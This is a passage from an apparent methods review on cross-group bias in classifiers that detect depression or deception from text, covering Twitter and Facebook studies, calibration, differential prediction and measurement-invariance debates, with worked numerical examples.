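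The 2025 results pool the two countries, so they can't fill in a new grid. *DecepGPT* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives a grid for four countries, but for video and sound instead of essays. It uses clips from national versions of the game show *To Tell the Truth*, in which one contestant has an unusual job and two others pretend to have it. There are 876 clips from the United States, 702 from Germany, 66 from Vietnam and 51 from Bulgaria. The average deceptive segment lasted under four seconds.

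Their models averaged 62.6 percent accuracy within a country and 57.7 percent across countries, a small loss that Huang and colleagues see as strong generalisation. But two in three contestants are lying, so always answering "lying" would score 66.7 percent if the test clips have the same mix. That would beat every result in the grid, including the best (64.7 percent, for the American model on American clips). The small loss is therefore not reassuring, because the models did poorly even within a country.

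For this reason it is better to fill a grid with balanced accuracy, which gives guessing the same score in every cell. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies that the model catches and the share of honest statements that it does not flag. A program that always answers "lying" catches every lie but also flags every honest statement, so it scores (100 + 0)/2 = 50 percent, however many people lie.

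### Depressed Twitter users in seven countries

The evidence on depression comes from social media posts. *Diverse Perspectives, Divergent Models* (Ali, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether classifiers trained on standard collections of tweets also work for people in other countries who write in English.

Ali and colleagues searched tweets from 2015 to 2022 for phrases such as "I'm depressed" and assigned each user to the country they had posted from most. They reviewed 1,556 of 16,112 possible cases by hand and judged 267 to be genuine disclosures of depression. The raters agreed with a kappa of .65, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. They added 264 control users from the same countries whose tweets did not contain the phrases. They also deleted the disclosures from the texts so that the classifiers couldn't rely on them.

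Ali and colleagues trained two kinds of model on two existing collections, and the table shows one of each kind. The word model is a logistic regression on weighted word counts, trained on tweets from the 2015 CLPsych research competition. The language model is MentalLongformer, pretrained by its developers on mental health text and fine-tuned by Ali and colleagues on a 2017 Twitter collection. Recall is the share of depressed users that the model found. The columns for wrongly flagged controls are estimates calculated from recall and F1, assuming each country had as many controls as depressed users.

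| Country | Depressed users | Word model: recall | F1 | Controls flagged | Language model: recall | F1 | Controls flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 64 | .53 | .66 | 5% | .84 | .64 | 80% |
| United Kingdom | 45 | .53 | .61 | 20% | .95 | .72 | 70% |
| Australia | 31 | .61 | .63 | 30% | .93 | .69 | 75% |
| South Africa | 35 | .45 | .53 | 25% | .71 | .67 | 40% |
| Philippines | 58 | .39 | .46 | 30% | .31 | .43 | 10% |
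| India | 19 | .10 | .19 | 0% | .68 | .70 | 25% |
| Nigeria | 15 | .13 | .23 | 0% | .33 | .45 | 15% |

Ali and colleagues conclude that the models work worse in the Global South, and the word model's results support this. It detected about half of the depressed users in the United States and Britain, but only 2 of 19 in India and 2 of 15 in Nigeria. With so few users, the Indian and Nigerian rates are very uncertain, but the word model probably does worse there than in the United States.

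The language model shows a different pattern. Its recall is much higher in the United States than in India (.84 against .68), but it also labels about 80 percent of the American controls as depressed, compared with only about 25 percent of the Indian ones. Its balanced accuracy is therefore about 53 percent in the United States, barely better than chance, and about 71 percent in India. In the other five countries it is around 60 to 65 percent, with no clear advantage for Britain and Australia over South Africa, the Philippines and Nigeria. The countries differ mainly in how readily the model labels people as depressed, whether or not they are.

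F1 hides this, because it ignores the controls that a model correctly leaves alone. With P as the share of flagged users who are really depressed and R as recall,

F1 = 2PR/(P + R)

A program that flags everyone as depressed has a recall of 1. If half the users are depressed, its precision is .5 and its F1 is .67, higher than the language model's .64 for Americans. When researchers compare F1 or recall across countries, they should also report the false alarms in each country.

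A large part of the loss in performance was unrelated to differences between countries. The language model had an F1 of .92 on held-out users from its own collection, but only .64 on the Americans in the new sample. The two collections differ in when people wrote the tweets and how researchers found the depressed users, and such differences alone can lower performance substantially.

The training collections don't record where users live, and Ali and colleagues had too few users per country to train a Nigerian or an Indian model. They therefore can't tell how much of the word model's poor result in Nigeria comes from gaps in the training data. Some of the misclassified posts they read mixed English with another language. One Filipino user, for example, began a message about feeling worthless in English and ended it in Tagalog, and an English-only classifier would miss the Tagalog part. They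 also note that people in some countries may disclose depression in phrases that weren't among the search terms. Those people would be missing from the sample, so the true recall could be even lower.

### Black and White Facebook users

*Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race* (Rai, Stade et al., 2024) trained models on Black and White Americans separately and tested each model on both groups. The 868 participants had filled in the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire and shared their Facebook status updates. Half were Black and half were White, matched on age and gender, and 76 percent were women.

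The researchers trained each model on 434 people, with five-fold cross-validation, and measured accuracy by the correlation between predicted and actual PHQ-9 scores. The main model used words and short phrases, LIWC categories and topics. They repeated the test with BERT embeddings, which gave the same pattern but lower correlations (shown in brackets).

| | Tested on White users | Tested on Black users |
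|---|---|---|
| Trained on White users | .39 (.35) | .13 (.10) |
| Trained on Black users | .20 (.16) | .13 (.06) |

The White model's correlation falls by .26, from .39 to .13, when it is applied to Black users. All of this drop is a difficulty gap. There is no training gap, because the model trained on Black users did no better on other Black users than the White model did. With 434 people, the 95 percent interval runs from about .31 to .47 for the correlation of .39 and from about .04 to .22 for the correlation of .13, so sampling error does not explain the difference between the groups.

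The earlier example about "I", which goes with depression among White but not Black Americans, also comes from this study. In the formula for a marker, a is higher for Black participants, who used "I", "me" and "my" more often overall, and b is close to zero. Rai and colleagues checked whether the link might be missing because Black users varied too little in their use of "I", but the spread was similar in both groups. Of the 23 topics about negative emotions that went with depression in the whole sample, five did so only among White users, including topics about worthlessness, self-criticism and not belonging.

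Rai and colleagues suggest that the difference in "I" may be related to how people see themselves. Some psychologists describe European Americans as thinking of the self mainly as independent, and Black Americans as combining independent and interdependent views. The study didn't measure anyone's view of the self, so this remains a guess. It would also explain only one marker, while the models could use thousands of words.

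Rai and colleagues consider two explanations for the low overall accuracy, one of which is that depression may not show in the language of Black people. That goes beyond their evidence, which consists of Facebook posts. In a letter in reply, *Do "Black individuals" really display no linguistic markers of depression?*, De Freitas (2024) argues that Facebook is very public, that many people consider it taboo to disclose mental illness, and that people who also face racism have more reason to discuss it only in private. If that is right, a classifier might work much better on a private essay or a message to a counsellor.

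The other explanation is that Black people show depression through markers the researchers didn't examine, such as tone of voice or speed of speech. Written posts can't rule this out. But the grid makes it less likely that Black users have their own, equally strong markers in the words themselves. If they did, a model trained on Black users should have found some of them and done well on other Black users. Instead it did better on White users (.20) than on Black users (.13). Accuracy was lower for Black users whichever group the model was trained on, which points towards causes in the test data, such as posts that reveal less or questionnaire scores that contain more error.

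However, 434 people is a small training set, and a weak signal takes more data to learn. With several thousand Black users, a training gap might appear that this study was too small to detect.

The more recent *Assessing Algorithmic Bias in Language-Based Depression Detection* (2025) found the opposite with large language models that received a few examples instead of full training. With one example, balanced accuracy was .84 for African American participants, .69 for Hispanic participants and .66 for White participants, and it was highest for African Americans in every version of the experiment. The difference between groups was statistically significant, but the significance test seems to have compared 20 results per group from repeated runs of the models, so it gives little indication of how the result would change with different people. Still, accuracy is evidently not always lower for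 Black Americans, and depends on the texts and the model.

### Gender and race together

Comparing accuracy by race alone can hide differences within each race. *Gender and Racial Fairness in Depression Research using Social Media* (Aguirre, Harrigian and Dredze, 2021) groups Twitter users by both race and gender. It uses CLPsych, a dataset Ali and colleagues later used, and a larger one called MULTITASK, which has 1,400 depressed users and 1,400 controls. Both datasets overrepresent White people and women compared with estimates of who is depressed among American Twitter users. The CLPsych training set contains no Hispanic men.

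Aguirre and colleagues had so few users in some groups that they combined Asian, Black and Hispanic people into one group, people of colour. In CLPsych, the classifier's F1 was .77 for White women, .76 for men of colour and only .41 for women of colour. In MULTITASK, women of colour had the highest F1 of any group, .91, and men of colour the lowest, .45, with White women and men at .84 and .83. Testing on only one dataset would therefore not have shown which group had low accuracy in the other.

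The figures for the smallest groups are probably very unstable. Aguirre and colleagues trained the classifier on 100 random resamples of the data and reported the average F1 with a 95 percent interval. For men of colour in CLPsych, the interval is ±.035. If it describes the average of the 100 runs, as it appears to, the F1 scores of individual runs had a standard deviation of about .18.

The race and gender labels are also estimates. The collections had no race labels, and their gender labels came from an outdated model, so Aguirre and colleagues inferred both from the tweets. Their classifiers were right about 82 percent of the time for race and 83 percent for gender. They kept only users for whom the classifier was more than 95 percent confident, which reduces errors but favours people whose vocabulary is most typical of their group. A Black engineer who tweets mainly about software could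 easily be dropped or counted as White.

As a possible remedy, Aguirre and colleagues then trained on equal numbers of users from each group and gradually added more. Accuracy rose for every group, but errors stayed more frequent for people of colour even when each group had supplied the same number of users. Accuracy for the smaller groups kept improving after their own users had run out and only White users were being added, which suggests that some markers carry over between groups.

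The other remedy was to balance the training data so that each group had an equal share. In MULTITASK, this narrowed the gap between men of colour and the other groups, mostly because performance fell for the others. F1 fell from .84 to .69 for White women and from .83 to .68 for White men, and rose from .45 to .48 for men of colour. Balancing meant discarding most White users' data, much of it useful.

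Their results on pronouns partly agree with those of Rai and colleagues. Depressed users generally wrote more tweets with first-person pronouns, but the difference disappeared for people of colour in CLPsych and for men of colour in MULTITASK. The analysis combined "I" and "we", which may have obscured a link with "I" alone, since Rai and colleagues found that less depressed people use "we" more.

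### When the criterion is to blame

A low correlation can also come from the questionnaire. Let x be the classifier's score, θ the person's true level of depression and y = θ + e the questionnaire score, where e is random error. The correlation between x and θ determines how good the classifier is, but researchers observe only the correlation between x and y. Two features of y can make the same classifier look worse in one group than in another.

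One is unreliability. Rearranging the earlier formula for an unreliable questionnaire gives the approximate correlation with true depression:

r(x, θ) = r(x, y)/√reliability

The other is a narrow range of scores. If everyone in a sample is about equally depressed, even an excellent classifier has little to tell apart, and the correlation falls. Suppose that a given increase in θ raises the classifier's score by the same amount in both groups, and that the scatter around this line is also the same. If the standard deviation of θ is u times as large in group A as in group B, and r is the correlation in group B, then the correlation R that group B would have with group A's wider spread follows from

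R/√(1 − R²) = u · r/√(1 − r²)

Reliability is 1 minus the ratio of error variance to total variance in y, so with the same amount of error, a narrower spread of scores also lowers reliability.

The correction could work as follows for the White model of Rai and colleagues, which had correlations of .392 and .132. The main text of their paper doesn't give the spread or reliability of PHQ-9 scores by race, so the values below are invented. Suppose the standard deviation is 6 points for White participants and 4.5 for Black participants, and the error variance is 4.7 in both groups.

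| Step | White participants | Black participants |
|---|---|---|
| Observed correlation | .392 | .132 |
| Reliability, 1 − 4.7/variance | 1 − 4.7/36 = .87 | 1 − 4.7/20.25 = .77 |
| Corrected for unreliability | .392/√.87 = .42 | .132/√.77 = .15 |
| Standard deviation of true depression | √(36 − 4.7) = 5.6 | √(20.25 − 4.7) = 3.9 |
| Corrected to the spread of White participants (u = 5.6/3.9 = 1.42) | .42 | .21 |

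The correction raises the correlation for Black participants from .13 to .21, but it also raises the correlation for White participants, to .42, so the classifier would still be only half as accurate for Black users. If the error variance is the same in both groups, a narrower range of scores could explain the whole difference only if the standard deviation for Black participants were about 3.1 points, roughly half that of White participants. That seems unlikely in a matched sample, and Rai and colleagues plot the word use of Black participants across the whole range of depression severity. But they recruited people online rather than at random, so the spread of scores is worth checking, which would take a few minutes with the individual scores.

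A narrow range of scores is a bigger danger when researchers recruit the two groups differently. If the university in Chennai recruited only students who had already gone to its counselling service, nearly all of them would have high questionnaire scores. The classifier could then seem to fail in Chennai even if it worked as well there as in the United States. Conversely, a sample that combines psychiatric inpatients with healthy volunteers has a very wide range of scores, which can make a mediocre classifier look excellent.

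Yes-or-no criteria have a similar problem. If a share ε of the labels is wrong, and the errors are equally common in both classes and unrelated to the text, a classifier with a true accuracy of A will seem to have an accuracy of

A(1 − ε) + (1 − A)ε

A classifier with a true accuracy of 80 percent will have a measured accuracy of 74 percent if one label in ten is wrong and 65 percent if one in four is. In the Twitter study, the controls were people who hadn't written that they were depressed. In countries where stigma is stronger, more depressed people would keep quiet and be counted as controls, so the classifier would look less accurate there even if it worked equally well everywhere.

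These corrections rest on uncertain estimates of reliability and spread, and they widen the confidence interval as they raise the correlation. In the example, the interval for Black participants goes from .04–.22 to about .06–.35. The correction for range also estimates the correlation in a population with a wider spread of depression than the university may have. If its students really do have similar levels of depression, the classifier will be of little use for ranking them, even if it would work well elsewhere. Researchers should therefore report the observed correlation first and the corrected one next to it, with the reliability and standard deviation for each group.

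### Large language models

A large language model that scores texts from instructions alone was not trained on essays from one country, so its results fit in a single row, with one accuracy for each group tested. Existing results may not be suitable for filling in that row, even when the scores are high. *Large Language Models for Mental Health* (Raihan, Puspo and colleagues, 2026) tested seven such models on detecting signs of depression or suicidal thoughts in eight datasets in Arabic, Bengali, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish and Thai. When told to reason step by step, GPT-4o reached an F1 between .84 and .95, which is high for languages that most earlier studies ignored.

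These F1 scores can't be compared with one another. The Portuguese dataset (.94) contains tweets about suicide labelled by experts, and the Russian one (.87) contains posts about depression from the social network VKontakte. The difference may come from the topic, the platform, the labelling or the language. In most of these datasets, the labels also apply to posts rather than people, so a high F1 shows that the model's labels for posts mostly match the annotators'.

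Scores also depend on the choice of model. In *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, Lin (2026) scored the same 189 interviews with 880 versions of language-model raters, which combined 11 open models with different instructions and scoring methods. The choice of model accounted for 30 percent of the variation in scores, while stable differences between the people interviewed accounted for only 10.5 percent. Some raters met the usual standard of an AUC of at least .70, which means that they scored a depressed person higher than a person who wasn't depressed in at least 70 percent of pairs. Two such raters picked at random still disagreed, on average, on whether to flag a person in 40 percent of cases.

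One model may do worse on Indian than on American texts while another does not, as the two classifiers in the Twitter study showed. The university should therefore include several models in its grid and treat an accuracy gap as established only if most of them show it.

A classifier can be equally accurate in two languages and still score people differently. In *Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o and Qwen3 sorted social media posts into four levels of depression severity, using English and Chinese versions with the same meaning. GPT-4o's accuracy was similar in both languages, at 44.6 percent in English and 43.3 percent in Chinese. But with Chinese prompts the models were less likely to choose the higher levels, especially for the most severe cases. If a counselling service used these labels to decide whom to call first, severely depressed people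 who write in Chinese would tend to wait longer.

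## Testing whether the same score means the same thing in each group

A model can be equally accurate for two groups even when its scores for one of them are shifted up or down, as happened when GPT-4o rated Chinese and English posts. Correlations within a group can't reveal such a shift, because adding the same amount to everyone's score doesn't change r. For reasons like this, Tay and colleagues treat equal accuracy as only prima facie evidence that a model is unbiased. The researcher also has to check whether people with the same score have the same level of the trait across groups.

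### One regression line or two

Suppose the classifier predicts distress on a seven-point scale, and the university in Chennai has scores and self-ratings for its own students and for an American sample. The researcher combines the two samples and fits

Y = b₀ + b₁S + b₂G + b₃(S × G) + e

Here Y is the self-rating, S is the classifier's score, G is 0 for Americans and 1 for students in Chennai, and e is error. If b₂ and b₃ are both zero, one line fits both groups, so a given score predicts the same distress in each. If b₂ is not zero, the lines have different intercepts, and if b₃ is not zero, they have different slopes. Either difference is called differential prediction. Psychologists use this regression to check whether ability tests predict academic performance the same way across groups, and Tay and colleagues suggest using it for classifiers.

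In an invented example, average distress equals the score among Americans and 1.5 + 0.4 × score in Chennai, so b₀ = 0, b₁ = 1, b₂ = 1.5 and b₃ = −0.6.

| Score | Average distress, Americans | Average distress, Chennai | The score in Chennai is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 0.3 too low |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | right |
| 3 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 0.3 too high |
| 4 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 0.9 too high |
| 5 | 5.0 | 3.5 | 1.5 too high |

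The lines cross at 2.5. If the average score in Chennai were 2.5, average distress there would be 2.5 too, and a researcher who compared only the averages would find nothing wrong. Tay and colleagues describe crossing lines like these to show that matching averages don't rule out bias.

Suppose the counselling service phones everyone who scores 4 or more. Americans who score exactly 4 have an average distress of 4, but students in Chennai with the same score average only 3.1. If individuals scatter around each line with a standard deviation of one point, half of the Americans who score 4 have a distress of at least 4, compared with 18 percent of the students in Chennai. Among people who score 2, about 4.5 percent of the students in Chennai have a distress of 4 or more, compared with 2.3 percent of the Americans. In Chennai, the service would therefore phone many students who are coping and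 miss more low scorers who aren't. Students in Chennai would average a distress of 4 only at a score of 6.25, which hardly anyone would reach.

The coefficient b₂ is easy to misread because it gives the gap between the lines at a score of 0, and the scale runs from 1 to 7. If the researcher first subtracts 4 from every score, b₂ becomes −0.9, which is the gap at the cut-off of 4.

Detecting a difference in slope also requires a large sample. If the scores and the scatter around the lines both have a standard deviation of one point, a study needs about 392 people per group to detect a slope difference of 0.2 four times out of five. A non-significant b₃ from 60 students is therefore weak evidence that the slopes are equal. In a sample of many thousands, a gap of 0.05 points can be significant but too small to matter in practice. Tay and colleagues warn that unequal group sizes and a narrow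 range of scores can distort the test. It is best to plot both lines with their confidence intervals and check the gap at the scores that matter.

### Calibration in each group

The regression assumes that the relation is a straight line. A calibration check doesn't. The researcher sorts people into bands by score and compares the average score in each band with the average criterion. One summary is

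E = Σ (nₖ/n) · |ȳₖ − s̄ₖ|

where nₖ is the number of people in band k, and ȳₖ and s̄ₖ are their average criterion and average score. Suppose 40 of 100 students in Chennai score 2, 30 score 3, 20 score 4 and 10 score 5. Using the errors in the table, E is 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.54 points.

If the researcher pools these students with 900 perfectly calibrated Americans who have the same spread of scores, E falls to 0.05. A score can therefore have a low E for the whole sample and still be badly calibrated for a small group within it, so each group needs its own E.

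For a yes-or-no condition, the score should be a probability. If a model gives each of 100 students a 30 percent chance of depression, about 30 of them should turn out to be depressed. Low and colleagues caution that many model outputs that look like confidence scores aren't well calibrated as probabilities.

A classifier can be well calibrated without being useful. A program that gave every student their group's average distress score would be perfectly calibrated, but its scores would not show which students in a group were more distressed. Researchers therefore have to report both calibration and accuracy.

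### Where the bias enters

A gap between the lines doesn't show what caused it. Tay and colleagues list what can differ between groups at each step in producing a classifier's score. Their examples are mostly about personality, but the steps also apply to distress or depression.

| Step | What can differ between groups | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion | How people answer the questionnaire | One group avoids high ratings |
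| Trait in this setting | How much of the trait people show there | Older people have a firmer career identity on LinkedIn than younger ones |
| Behaviour | How people express the same level of the trait | Americans and Chinese people differ in how they express politeness |
| Features | How well the software captures the behaviour | Speech recognition makes more mistakes with dialects |
| Choice of features | Which features the model uses for each group | Words for one group, facial expressions for another |
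| Weights | How much each feature counts for each group | "I" counts double for one group |

Errors from one step carry over to the next. If software transcribes a dialect badly, a second program may misjudge the emotion in the transcript, and a third may then misjudge the speaker's personality. Tay and colleagues therefore recommend checking the steps in order, ideally with groups that have the same distribution of criterion scores. To tell whether groups differ in behaviour or only in the features the software extracts, people can count a behaviour by hand in a sample of texts and compare their counts with the software's. If readers find that Tamil-speaking students mention fatigue as often as Americans do, but the software finds half as many mentions in the Tamil-speaking students' texts, the word list is causing the gap.

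The last two rows are more debatable. Tay and colleagues consider a model biased if it uses different features or weights for different groups, even if it gives the right scores, because it measures each group in a different way. But they acknowledge that everyday language, unlike test questions, isn't designed to suit everyone, and two groups may express the same trait in different words. Separate models may then be the only way to give equal scores to people with equal levels of the trait. Tay and colleagues leave it to researchers to justify separate models, and find them easier to accept if the features are variants of the same thing, such as different words with the same meaning.

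### Testing single markers

Test developers' method for detecting item bias, also called differential item functioning, works for markers too. The researcher regresses the marker's share of each text on the criterion, the group, and the product of the two. The group coefficient shows whether the marker's baseline differs between the groups, and the product's coefficient shows whether its slope on the criterion differs.

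Groups can differ both in how often people without depression use a word and in how much its use rises with depression, as Black and White Facebook users did for the pronoun "I". In an invented example, depression runs from 0 to 4, and the classifier adds 0.3 points for every percentage point of first-person words. In group A, these words make up 5 percent of the text when depression is 0 and half a percentage point more for each level above that. In group B, they make up 6 percent at every level. First-person words therefore make group B's scores 0.3 points higher than group A's at level 0, the same at level 2, and 0.3 points lower at level 4.

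Biases in single markers can also cancel out in the total. *Delegation Asymmetry in Agentic Recommender Systems* (2026) gives an example from a questionnaire rather than from text. It asked people, in two language versions, about letting AI agents make contact for them on dating apps. Two of the seven questions, both about accepting contact from someone else's agent, worked differently across the versions. A model that treated all seven as equivalent showed almost no difference between the language groups. When the researchers let those two questions differ, they found that the English group was somewhat more willing to accept such contact, a difference that adding up the answers would have hidden.

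Testing many markers produces false alarms, about two for 40 markers at a 5 percent threshold. Dividing the threshold by the number of tests, here to 0.125 percent, solves this but makes real differences harder to detect.

Tay and colleagues suggest removing a set of features and checking whether the gap between the groups shrinks. Fine-tuned language models don't have a list of markers to remove, but researchers can delete all mentions of exams, for example, from the essays and score them again. They can also use a test from Low and colleagues, giving the model a list of typical expressions of a construct and counting how many it detects. For Chennai, the list could come from the interviews with students and include the Indian English use of "tension" for worry or stress.

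Rewording a text can also change its score, so researchers need to measure how much. *Lost in Translation* (Kumar, 2026) used this approach to study stereotypes in ten language models, not traits in people. The items' original scores correlated at .48 with their scores after rewording in English, but at only .23 with their scores after translation into seven other languages. Average scores in the other languages were closer to neutral, but an average can't distinguish weaker bias from a different pattern of scores across the same items. A researcher who swaps an American expression for an Indian one can likewise compare the change in score with the change after an ordinary rewording.

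### Writing prompts as test items

Measurement invariance means that a measure relates to its construct in the same way in every group. Researchers usually test it on a questionnaire with a factor model, which treats each answer as a sign of one underlying trait:

xⱼ = τⱼ + λⱼξ + δⱼ

Here xⱼ is the answer to question j, ξ is the person's level of the trait, the loading λⱼ is how much the answer rises with the trait, the intercept τⱼ is the expected answer when ξ is zero, and δⱼ is the part of the answer the trait doesn't explain.

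Text has no fixed items, as Low and colleagues point out. A whole essay is more like one sitting of a test than an answer to one question. But a researcher can create items by asking everyone to write on several prompts, such as the past week, sleep and energy, people close to them, and plans for next month. The classifier scores each essay separately, and the researcher treats the four scores as item scores. The researcher needs at least four prompts because a model with one trait fits almost any three scores perfectly.

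| Level of invariance | What has to be the same in both groups | Meaning for the essays | What it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which scores reflect the trait | The four scores go together in each group | No comparison of scores yet |
| Metric | Loadings | A rise in depression raises each prompt's score equally | Comparing how depression relates to other variables |
| Scalar | Loadings and intercepts | Equally depressed writers get the same average score on each prompt | Comparing group averages |
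| Strict | Also the variance of δⱼ | Scores scatter equally around the trait | Some further comparisons |

The researcher fits a model for each level in turn and checks whether the added constraints make the fit much worse. Under a common rule, the researcher rejects the stricter model if the comparative fit index, which runs from 0 to 1, falls by more than .01. If the students in Chennai score 0.8 points lower than equally depressed Americans on the prompt about people close to them, but not on the other three, scalar invariance fails for that prompt, perhaps because the students avoid criticising their families in writing.

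*Does strict invariance matter?* (Tse, Lai and Zhang, 2023) shows that if a classifier gives categories such as "mild" and "severe" instead of numbers, comparing observed averages requires strict invariance, not just scalar invariance.

One weakness of this design is that scores for free text can be unreliable. *Measuring Psychological States Through Semantic Projection* (2026) compared answers about depression, anxiety and worry that people gave by choosing words from a list or by writing words, phrases or a whole text. A program placed the answers on a scale between opposite meanings. Scores from whole texts correlated less strongly with questionnaires than scores from words and phrases, and were much less consistent, though some other ways of scoring the same texts did about as well as the shorter formats. Collecting several essays per person makes the scores more reliable, but it also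 tires people.

The other, more fundamental weakness is that the test can't detect a bias that affects every prompt equally. If the classifier scores every essay from Chennai a point too low, the four intercepts fall together. The whole point then appears in the model as lower depression in Chennai, and the essays pass the test for scalar invariance. Adding the questionnaire to the model as a fifth indicator would reveal the shift, because the questionnaire doesn't depend on the classifier. But the researcher couldn't tell from the model whether the classifier or the questionnaire was wrong.

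A fixed scoring rule doesn't replace a test of invariance. *Measuring Psychological Constructs from Social Media Text Using the Word Embedding Projection* (2026) scores text on axes between pairs of opposite words and keeps these axes the same across samples. This avoids one source of instability, which is that a model can represent the same word differently in different contexts. But the paper acknowledges that fixed axes aren't a full test of invariance.

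### From the trait to the score and back

Scalar invariance means that equally depressed people get the same score on average, whatever their group. A counsellor, though, knows the score and wants to know how depressed the person is. *Beyond Scalar Invariance* (Sočan, 2026) shows that even when scalar invariance holds, people from different groups with the same score may not be equally depressed on average.

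The reason is that a high score is partly luck. The best estimate of a person's true level lies between the person's score and the group's average:

E(T | S) = μ(1 − ρ) + ρS

The best estimate of a person's true level is μ + ρ(S − μ), where S is the person's score, μ is their group's average and ρ is the reliability of the scores in that group. Suppose both groups average 3, but reliability is .8 among Americans and .5 in Chennai. For a person who scores 5, the best estimate is 4.6 in the American group and 4.0 in Chennai, even though the classifier doesn't favour either group. If reliability is .8 in both groups but the averages are 3 and 2, the estimates are 4.6 and 4.4. Sočan finds that the problem is small when reliability is high and similar in both groups.

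Sočan connects this to a result by the psychometrician Roger Millsap. Measurement invariance and predictive invariance, in which the same score predicts the same outcome in every group, can both hold only under narrow conditions. Two groups' regression lines may therefore differ because scores are noisier in one group or because the groups' averages differ, and not because any marker favours one group. Noise could partly explain the flat line for Chennai in the earlier example. A cut-off would treat the students unfairly in either case. Replacing markers would help if they were biased, while longer essays or more of them would reduce noise.

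Yes-or-no classifiers have the same conflict. Suppose a classifier flags 60 percent of the depressed people in each of two groups of 1,000 (its recall), and half of the people it flags in each group are depressed (its predictive value, or precision). Depression affects 10 percent of one group and 20 percent of the other.

| | 10 percent depressed | 20 percent depressed |
|---|---|---|
| Depressed people | 100 | 200 |
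| Correctly flagged | 60 | 120 |
| Wrongly flagged | 60 | 120 |
| People who aren't depressed | 900 | 800 |
| False-positive rate | 60/900 = 6.7% | 120/800 = 15% |

Someone who isn't depressed is more than twice as likely to be flagged in the second group. With p for the share of people who are depressed, PV for predictive value and R for recall, the false-positive rate is

FPR = p/(1 − p) · (1 − PV)/PV · R

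If PV and R are the same in both groups, the false-positive rate has to rise with p, unless everyone the classifier flags is depressed. Equalising the error rates instead makes the predictive values differ. With a recall of 60 percent and a false-positive rate of 6.7 percent in both groups, the predictive value is 50 percent in the first group and 69 percent in the second. No adjustment of the classifier can make all three measures equal as long as the rates of depression differ and it flags some people who are not depressed.

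A counsellor deciding whether to follow up a flag needs the predictive value, while a student who isn't depressed and doesn't want a note on file cares more about the false-positive rate. Tay and colleagues distinguish measurement bias from fairness, which they regard as a broader social concept that also covers equal treatment and, for some people, equal outcomes. A classifier that flags more people in the group with more depression isn't biased for that reason alone, but the university may still find the result unacceptable.

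### When the criterion is biased

Tests that compare the classifier with a criterion, such as a questionnaire or a diagnosis, all share a weakness because they measure the classifier's bias minus the criterion's bias. For example, if both score students in Chennai 0.8 points too low, the test shows no bias. If only the criterion does, an accurate classifier appears to score those students 0.8 points too high.

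| Classifier's bias | Questionnaire's bias | Gap the researcher sees | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Unbiased (correct) |
| −0.8 | 0 | −0.8 | Scores too low (correct) |
| −0.8 | −0.8 | 0 | Unbiased (wrong) |
| 0 | −0.8 | +0.8 | Scores too high (wrong) |

The third row is a likely case, because one cause can affect both measures. A student who doesn't want to admit to distress may play it down in the essay and choose low numbers on the questionnaire. In the fourth row, the university would reject a sound classifier, or "correct" it until it scored everyone 0.8 points too low. Depression rates also come from the questionnaire, so a biased questionnaire can create or hide the difference in depression rates that makes the error rates differ.

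Tay and colleagues recommend testing the questionnaire for measurement bias first or, where that isn't possible, using one that earlier research has found to be equivalent across the groups. Two short personality questionnaires, the Mini-IPIP and the Big Five Inventory, have passed such tests for men and women, but this is not evidence about a Tamil translation of either. Tay and colleagues reject the more radical view that nobody can ever show a criterion to be unbiased, because it would mean psychologists could never compare groups.

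A more practical safeguard is to use two criteria that are unlikely to be wrong in the same way, such as a questionnaire and a clinical interview. If the classifier looks unbiased when judged against one but biased when judged against the other, at least one of the criteria must be biased.

### Checks against other variables

The researcher can also check whether the score relates to other variables as the construct should. A depression score should correlate with poor sleep and loneliness, and hardly at all with typing speed or fluency in English. Low and colleagues describe a model that scores paranoia from text. Its scores correlated positively with clinical ratings of paranoia and negatively with measures of anxiety and depression, so it was not just detecting general distress.

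These checks are most useful when the researcher repeats them in each group. If the classifier's score correlates with fluency at −.05 among Americans and −.40 among writers in Chennai, while the questionnaire correlates with fluency at −.05 in both groups, the classifier is probably treating simple or faulty English as a sign of depression. The classifier's overall correlation with the questionnaire might be only slightly lower, and would not show the reason.

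An experiment gives stronger evidence. Low and colleagues suggest randomly assigning people to a relaxing task or one that makes them anxious, then asking them to write about how they feel. A valid anxiety score should be lower after the relaxing task. If a researcher ran this in Ohio and Chennai, and the score differed by a full point between the two tasks in Ohio but by 0.3 points in Chennai, the classifier would probably be picking up anxiety less well in Chennai. This method doesn't need a questionnaire, but it only works for passing states such as anxiety, not for lasting ones such as depression. The anxiety task may also be more stressful in one place than the other, so the researcher should record something else that anxiety affects, such as heart rate.

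Two measures can agree and both be wrong, so Low and colleagues rank agreement with related measures below agreement with a criterion known to be valid, when there is one.

### The dispute over strict standards

Many methodologists consider invariance a precondition for comparing groups. In *The Dire Disregard of Measurement Invariance Testing in Psychological Science*, Maassen, D'Urso and colleagues argue that comparisons of averages are meaningful and unbiased only if the scale is invariant. But scales often fail tests of invariance when a study covers many countries.

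The political scientist Christian Welzel thinks the standard itself is at fault. His work with Ronald Inglehart uses international surveys to measure emancipative values, such as support for free choice and equality. In a reply that Rudnev (2016) published as *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism*, Welzel objected that researchers reject useful measures when they put internal coherence, the correlation among a measure's questions, first. He thinks strong links between a measure and the outside variables it should relate to matter more.

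Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2023) show in *Non-invariance?* that when countries have very different averages on a scale with fixed end points, the arithmetic of the scale is a main cause of failed invariance tests. If 80 percent of people in a country say yes to one yes-or-no question and 95 percent say yes to another, the correlation between the answers can't exceed .46, even if everyone understands both questions perfectly. In a country where half the people say yes to each, it can reach 1. The loadings will then differ between the countries for a reason unrelated to culture. Welzel and colleagues conclude that a failed test doesn't show that people understand the questions differently, and that the failure doesn't affect how the measure relates to other variables.

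Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2023), in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, reply that factor models for ordered categories already deal with answers near the end of a scale. Welzel and colleagues also argue that the answers don't have to correlate, because the questions jointly make up the value being measured instead of being signs of it. Meuleman and colleagues reject this idea as insufficiently justified. The most important objection is that interpreting links between the scores and outside variables across countries already assumes that the scores are comparable, so those links can't prove it.

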